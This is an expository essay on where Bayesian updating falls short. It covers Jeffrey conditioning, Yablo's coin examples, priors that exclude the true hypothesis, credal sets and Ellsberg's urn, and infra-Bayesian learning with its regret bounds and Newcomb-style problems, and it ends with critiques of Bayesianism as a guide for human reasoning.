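Demski adds an argument about calibration. If events that a person calls 80% likely keep happening 90% of the time, a bettor can bet on them at odds between those two figures and profit in the long run. This counts as exploitation under the logical induction criterion, though it isn't a Dutch book in the usual sense because the bettor might lose for a while.

He also thinks people should follow Bayes' theorem on average. If they will soon learn whether E is true, their present credence in H given E should equal the credence in H they expect to have if they learn that E is true. He offers this as a guideline that may need further conditions. He doesn't think people should trust whatever they come to believe next. They can trust the result of thinking longer and still refuse a pill that would rearrange their opinions.

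### Whether there is always a certain observation

An orthodox Bayesian can answer that Jeffrey should have looked further for a statement that the observer is certain of. The person by the candle may be unsure of the colour but is presumably certain of how it looked. For a machine, the certain statement might be "my inference program received this message". The machine can then work out how probable that message would be for each colour, allowing for a faulty camera, and conditionalize in the usual way.

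Demski answers with an imagined dialogue in which Jeffrey keeps asking which statement is certain. "I had some experience" is certain, but it doesn't explain a credence of 0.70 in green. The light on the retina would explain it, but nobody knows that in detail. The eye processes the signal before sending it on, the optic nerve adds noise, and the brain processes it again, so it isn't obvious where observation ends and inference begins. One reader objected that there must be some boundary around whatever does the updating. Demski admitted he hadn't seen Jeffrey offer a way to do without one.

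The orthodox reply works fairly well for the cloth, at least for a machine with a clear input channel, but much less well for thought. Suppose someone calculates the 87,653rd digit of pi and sees a 7 on the screen. "The program printed a 7" is as certain as any observation. But if they knew the program, the probability axioms already required them to be certain of what a working computer would print, so conditioning on that observation can't explain what they learned about pi.

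Demski accepts that any change of credence can be written afterwards as an update on virtual evidence, as long as no credence rises from 0. For a logical inductor, though, the likelihoods would come from comparing the old prices with the new ones. The algorithm found the new prices by balancing all the traders' orders, without first assigning a probability to that balance under each hypothesis. The Bayesian description is correct, but it doesn't help anyone work out the new credences.

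### Learning a fact in different ways

Yablo argues that conditionalization can go wrong even when someone does become certain of a statement. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and you have bet that all three will land heads. You then learn that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads, in one of three ways:

| How you learn it | Al's and Betty's both heads | All three heads |
|---|---|---|
| A sign says that it isn't true that neither landed heads | 1/3 | 1/6 |
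| You see one of the two coins land heads, but can't tell whose it is | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| You see a coin showing heads, look again, and see one that is as likely as not to be the other coin | 3/4 | 3/8 |

Before the news, your credence that both coins landed heads, given that at least one did, was 1/3. Conditioning on "at least one landed heads" leaves it at 1/3, which is right only for the sign. In the other cases, you also get some evidence about how the statement came to be true, so your credence given that statement changes, which violates rigidity.

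Yablo's alternative, active conditioning, averages over the facts you may have been looking at. In the second case you saw either Al's heads or Betty's, with equal probability. Either way, the other coin has a 1/2 chance of being heads, so the probability of two heads is 1/2. In the third case there is a 1/2 chance that you saw both coins, which makes two heads certain, and a 1/2 chance that you saw one coin twice, which leaves a 1/2 chance that the other is heads. The average probability of two heads is therefore 3/4.

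The obvious Bayesian reply, which also solves the Monty Hall problem, is to condition on everything you learned, including how you learned it. In the second case you learned that the coin on the left landed heads, and ordinary conditioning on that gives 1/2. Yablo doesn't think this reply is definitely wrong, but he objects that a full description of two glimpses a few seconds apart would be bafflingly complicated, and that nobody has a credence ready for what it would imply. A rule that works only after someone has found the right description is not much use for deciding what to believe. That objection is fair for the third case, but in the second the description only has to specify that the coin was the one on the left.

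Yablo's boldest claim is that two logically equivalent statements can support different conclusions. Suppose your ankle has a 50% chance of being sprained and, independently, a 50% chance of being broken. If the doctor says "sprained", your credence in a break should stay at 50%. If she says "sprained, or sprained and broken", Yablo thinks your credence should rise, perhaps to 75%, even though the two statements are true in the same circumstances. A Bayesian can explain the rise by treating the doctor's choice of words as evidence, since she probably wouldn't have mentioned a break if she had ruled it out. Yablo considers this reply in a note and says it has "a retrograde, positivist, feel", which is more a complaint about style than an argument.

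## When the true explanation is not on the list

Suppose a coin lands heads once, tails 5 times, heads 25 times, tails 125 times and so on, with each run five times as long as the last. An agent watching it considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 2/3 of the time or 1/3 of the time, and starts by giving them even odds. Each head doubles the odds of a bias towards heads, and each tail halves them.

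| Latest run | Total heads | Total tails | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 0 | 2:1 for a bias towards heads |
| 5 tails | 1 | 5 | 16:1 for a bias towards tails |
| 25 heads | 26 | 5 | about 2 million to 1 for a bias towards heads |
| 125 tails | 26 | 130 | about 2 × 10³¹ to 1 for a bias towards tails |

The agent applies Bayes' theorem correctly, but both of its hypotheses are false, so its prior lacks a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true explanation no probability. Its odds never settle and swing further each time.

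This agent predicts poorly even when the coin is fair. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski points out that if the agent considers only two equal and opposite biases, its odds wander at random and keep returning to even. Each time they do, the next toss moves its credence in one of the biases from 1/2 to 2/3. Over a long series the agent scores about −1.085 bits per toss, while someone who always says 50% scores −1. An agent that ignored the tosses and left its odds at 1:1 would also say 50% every time, so it would predict better than the one that updates.

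Updating still guarantees that the agent's total logarithmic score stays within 1 bit of the better hypothesis's score. After 156 tosses of the first coin, the agent's score is −118 bits. This is better than the −156 bits it would have scored by always predicting 50%, because it expects tails during most of each long run of tails. But a hypothesis that each toss has a 90% chance of matching the one before would have scored −34 bits.

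In MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, Demski and Garrabrant note that, despite this guarantee, an agent may be badly calibrated when none of its hypotheses is true, and its estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may be wrong. Solomonoff's prior predicts nearly as well in the long run as any computable predictor, even in a world that no computer could simulate, but the known proofs that an agent using it will act well assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true.

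A longer list of hypotheses helps with some coins. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) considers Laplace's rule, which allows for every possible bias. If heads and tails alternate, the rule's estimate settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best that any fixed bias can do. If each run is twice as long as the last, the estimate swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Demski imagines a Bayesian who adds the missing pattern to the prior after each such example, and an opponent who then thinks of another example. He isn't sure who would win. The opponent's better argument is that the real world can't be on any agent's list, because it contains the agent and others who may predict what the agent expects and do something else.

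### Catch-all hypotheses and tests

The agent can add the hypothesis "something else", but to update its probability, the agent has to say how probable each toss is if something else is true. If it answers 50%, "something else" is the same as the fair-coin hypothesis. After 52 tosses of the first coin, with 26 heads and 26 tails, this hypothesis is favoured over each of the biased ones by 21:1. By the end of that run of tails, the bias towards tails is favoured over it by more than 400 billion to 1. If the agent gives no answer, it can't use Bayes' theorem to update the probability of "something else".

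The agent could instead test the assumption, shared by both hypotheses, that the tosses are independent. If they were, every order of the 26 heads and 5 tails in the first 31 tosses would be equally likely, and the five tails would be consecutive in only 27 of the 169,911 possible orders, or about 1 in 6,300. An agent that checked this then would have good reason to drop both hypotheses, even though the odds favored one over the other by 2 million to 1.

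Such a test can show that something is wrong, but it doesn't supply a better hypothesis or a prior for it. The agent also has to decide which patterns to look for and how improbable a result must be before it gives up its model. With enough data, nearly every model of real measurements fails some test, even if it predicts well. An agent that replaces its prior by a known rule, instead of conditionalizing, is also open to the same Dutch book as the sailor.

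### Sets of probabilities and Ellsberg's urn

Another approach replaces the single probability with a set of probabilities. Instead of a credence of 0.4 in rain, an agent might have every number from 0.3 to 0.45. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), such models have a long history. Philosophers call the set a credal set if it is closed and convex, which means it includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members.

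The best-known argument for such sets comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, who published it in 1961. The urn that Hanany and Klibanoff used, with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions, is a version of his. Suppose a winning bet pays $100:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Expected payoff in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | $33 |
| Red | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
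| Red or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

People commonly prefer a bet on black to a bet on red, and a bet on "red or yellow" to a bet on "black or yellow". No single probability for red fits both preferences, since the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3. Both choices make sense for someone who values each bet by its lowest expected payoff across the set of probabilities and picks the bet with the highest value. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preferences in 1989.

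A defender of single probabilities can reply that the danger in betting on red is easy to remove by tossing a fair coin to choose between red and yellow. The bet then wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, the same as a bet on black.

The worst-case rule also becomes costly over time. Suppose an agent holds the "red or yellow" ticket and hears that the ball isn't yellow. If it conditionalizes every distribution in its set, the chance of red now ranges from 0 to 2/3 and the chance of black from 1/3 to 1. It will therefore pay $10 to exchange its ticket for one on black. Before the draw, it would have valued a plan to switch after such news at $23 in the worst case, and keeping the ticket at $67. So it would have paid up to $43 then to avoid hearing the news.

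A very wide set can also prevent learning. Suppose an agent's credence in a hypothesis ranges over everything between 0 and 1. However strong the evidence, some numbers in the range are so close to 0 or 1 that updating barely moves them, so the updated range is still everything between 0 and 1. The philosopher Susanna Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects to maximally wide ranges partly because they rule out learning in certain cases. A range from 10% to 90% allows learning, since evidence of 16:1 moves it to 64% to 99%, but then someone has to justify the 10% and the 90%.

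People who accept sets of distributions need not plan for the worst case. They could follow a rule like Nau's, under which an agent prefers one act to another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Such an agent has no preference between black and red. DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) argues against always having precise credences, and warns that indeterminate ones might leave people with no idea how their decisions affect the distant future.

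### Infra-Bayesianism

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel announced a theory of learning built on credal sets. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world while leaving the rest open. Kosoy gave an example on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits, and one hypothesis is that every second bit is 0. This hypothesis contains every distribution with that property, so it can be true even if the other bits are too complicated for any computer to predict. An ordinary Bayesian would have to average those distributions into one, which would make definite predictions about the other bits too.

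The agent gives each hypothesis a prior weight. If wᵢ is the weight of hypothesis i and Sᵢ is its set of distributions, the agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

Σ wᵢ × (lowest expected utility of π under any distribution in Sᵢ)

If every set has only one member, this is ordinary expected utility.

Gelb explains the advantage with a bet. A predictor, Omega, has two yes-or-no questions and will ask one of them. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other. He also thinks Omega's choice of question has no bearing on whether he is right. He expects to gain 5 cents, so he bets. But Omega knows the answers and can foresee Bob's. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one he gets wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian,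 uses a set of probability distributions that covers every way Omega might choose the question. Every way of betting then loses money in the worst case, so she refuses.

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, although Bob can still win a single round. A more suspicious Bayesian could also have refused, if he assigned enough probability to Omega choosing against him. Gelb replies that Bob would then need an odd theory of causes, in which his answer appears to influence the truth.

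### Updating without breaking plans

Kosoy and Appel's update rule removes the inconsistency that arose with the urn. It attaches a fixed credit, b, to each distribution in the set. In the notation of Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a distribution μ with scale λ and credit b gives a payoff f the value

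λ × E[f] + b

where E is the average under μ. When the agent makes an observation, it keeps only the part of μ that fits. It then adds to b whatever its plan would have earned, on average, in the cases now ruled out. Finally, it rescales all the values together, which doesn't affect its choices.

Suppose the urn holds r red balls and the agent, holding the "red or yellow" ticket, learns that the ball isn't yellow. The agent credits that distribution with (80 − r)/120 × $100, the ticket's expected payout from yellow. Staying with red adds r/120 × $100, for a total of $67 whatever r is. Switching to black adds $33, but if r is 80 there are no yellow balls and so no credit, which leaves a total of only $33. The agent therefore stays with red. If neither bet had paid on yellow, there would have been no credit for any r, and the agent would have chosen black. In both cases it keeps its original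 plan, as Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rules also allow.

The credit depends on payoffs and plans, so the updated beliefs do too. Two infra-Bayesians with the same prior and evidence can end up with different beliefs because they want different things. Bayesians usually regard the separation of beliefs from desires as a strength of their theory, and infra-Bayesianism gives up part of that separation.

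### Predictors

The credits also lead the agent to pay in counterfactual mugging, because after heads it still counts what its policy would have earned after tails. For Newcomb's problem, Kosoy uses a hypothesis in which Omega can make any prediction, but the agent gets infinite utility if the prediction is false. The agent never observes a false prediction, so the hypothesis fits everything it sees. Since a false prediction can never be the worst case, the agent plans as though Omega will be right. It values taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000, so it takes one. Kosoy and Appel later replaced the infinite utility with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event.

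*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's introduction to the theory, extends this treatment to other cases for agents that face the same problem repeatedly. One of these cases is like the termite letter. The part titled *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives the definitions.

The method fails in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Suppose Omega puts in the million only if it predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing the money. In the worst case, Omega predicts that the agent would take both and leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so nothing tests the prediction, and a policy of taking one box earns no reward. The theory therefore requires "pseudocausality", meaning that outcomes can't depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has zero probability. If there is a small chance that the box is full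 whatever Omega predicts, the agent does take one box. It can create a similar chance by sometimes acting at random, but Kosoy finds that solution "a little hacky".

### What infra-Bayesian agents can learn

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure learning by regret, which is the total reward the agent could have guaranteed itself by knowing the true hypothesis from the start, minus the reward it receives. In a repeated choice with a suitable linear structure, the regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Part of their method imitates a prediction market. They did not show that a computer could run it in a reasonable time.

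*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient method for one class of these problems. For each act, the agent keeps a range of average outcomes that it considers possible. It picks the act with the best worst case, penalizing outcomes outside the range rather than ruling them out. If the observed averages stray too far outside the range, the agent widens it. It rarely has to do this, and in between it earns close to what it could have guaranteed. Kosoy and Pathak proved a regret bound of about T^(2/3), which an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, improved to about √T.

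The efficient class is narrow because the possible acts and the possible outcomes must each form a ball. If the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions), the problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for such problems. The guarantee also requires at least one partial hypothesis on the list to be correct, which is weaker than requiring the full true explanation to be there. It compares the agent with a cautious expert who knows that hypothesis, so an agent can meet the guarantee and still miss better opportunities.

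Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices. In one experiment, the agent chose between two arms, one of which paid more often. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent gave no probability to being in a risky world and planned for the worst, while an ordinary Bayesian agent had a definite prior. Their median regrets were:

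| Actual chance of a risky world | Bayesian's prior for a risky world | Bayesian's regret | Infra-Bayesian's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

Caution protected the agent from a disastrous prior but led to nearly 100 times as much regret when the world was usually safe. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the true explanation is missing from the list, because the Bayesian's list included risky worlds, with a low probability. The agent also took one box in a small version of Newcomb's problem whenever the predictor was accurate enough, but Aryal and colleagues had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

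### Advice for people who cannot do the calculation

Kosoy told AXRP that she hadn't thought much about applying infra-Bayesianism to human rationality. Critics of LessWrong doubt that even the ordinary Bayesian ideal is much use there. The writer David Chapman argues that finding a good way to describe a problem is often most of the work, and that people can't apply Bayes' theorem until they have done it. Anyone who noticed that each run of the coin was five times as long as the last would no longer need the theorem. A discussion of Chapman's criticism concluded that LessWrong's most valuable lessons are simple insights about reasoning that people can understand without the Bayesian framework. The Good Judgment Project's training fits this view, since it improved forecasts without requiring anyone to use Bayes' theorem in calculations.

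Richard Ngo's main objections in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* come from the philosophy of science. Bayesians give credences to statements that are either true or false, but many useful claims are only roughly true, and scientists reason with models they know to be imperfect. A Bayesian should be almost certain that Newton's theory of gravity is false, yet engineers rely on it to steer spacecraft. A Bayesian can answer by giving a high credence to a different statement, such as that Newton's theory will predict a probe's position to within a kilometre. This works, and Kosoy's partial hypotheses can express the same idea. But the credence is then about how well a model serves a purpose, which is close to what Ngo wants.

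Yudkowsky replies to such critics in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* that Bayesian theory is a law for judging methods, and that people can accept it without using it as a method. Similarly, one route through a maze may be the shortest even if no practical procedure would find it. LessWrong's *law thinking* compares this to the way physics limits what engineers can build, and Yudkowsky's older comparison with the Carnot engine makes the same point.

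Yudkowsky's reply answers the complaint that nobody can carry out the full calculation well, but it is less helpful to someone with a short list of hypotheses. With the fair coin, the agent that refused to update broke the law and predicted better than the one that obeyed it. Yudkowsky could say that the law was not at fault, because a reasoner with a fuller list would also have predicted 50%. But someone who doesn't know what is missing from their list can't tell which departures from the law would bring them closer to that reasoner's predictions. *Against strong bayesianism* accepts Bayesian statistics but denies that an ideal of this kind should shape how we think about less capable agents.

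Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer who complains that nobody could run a theorist's model, and a theorist who replies that its purpose is to help people understand something. They agree with the theorist but sympathize with the programmer, because they worry that a model can be so impractical that it no longer resembles what it is meant to explain. The ideal Bayesian is bigger than the world it studies and can represent every possible version of that world. A reasoner inside the world can't do this, so it has to form beliefs without a complete list of explanations.
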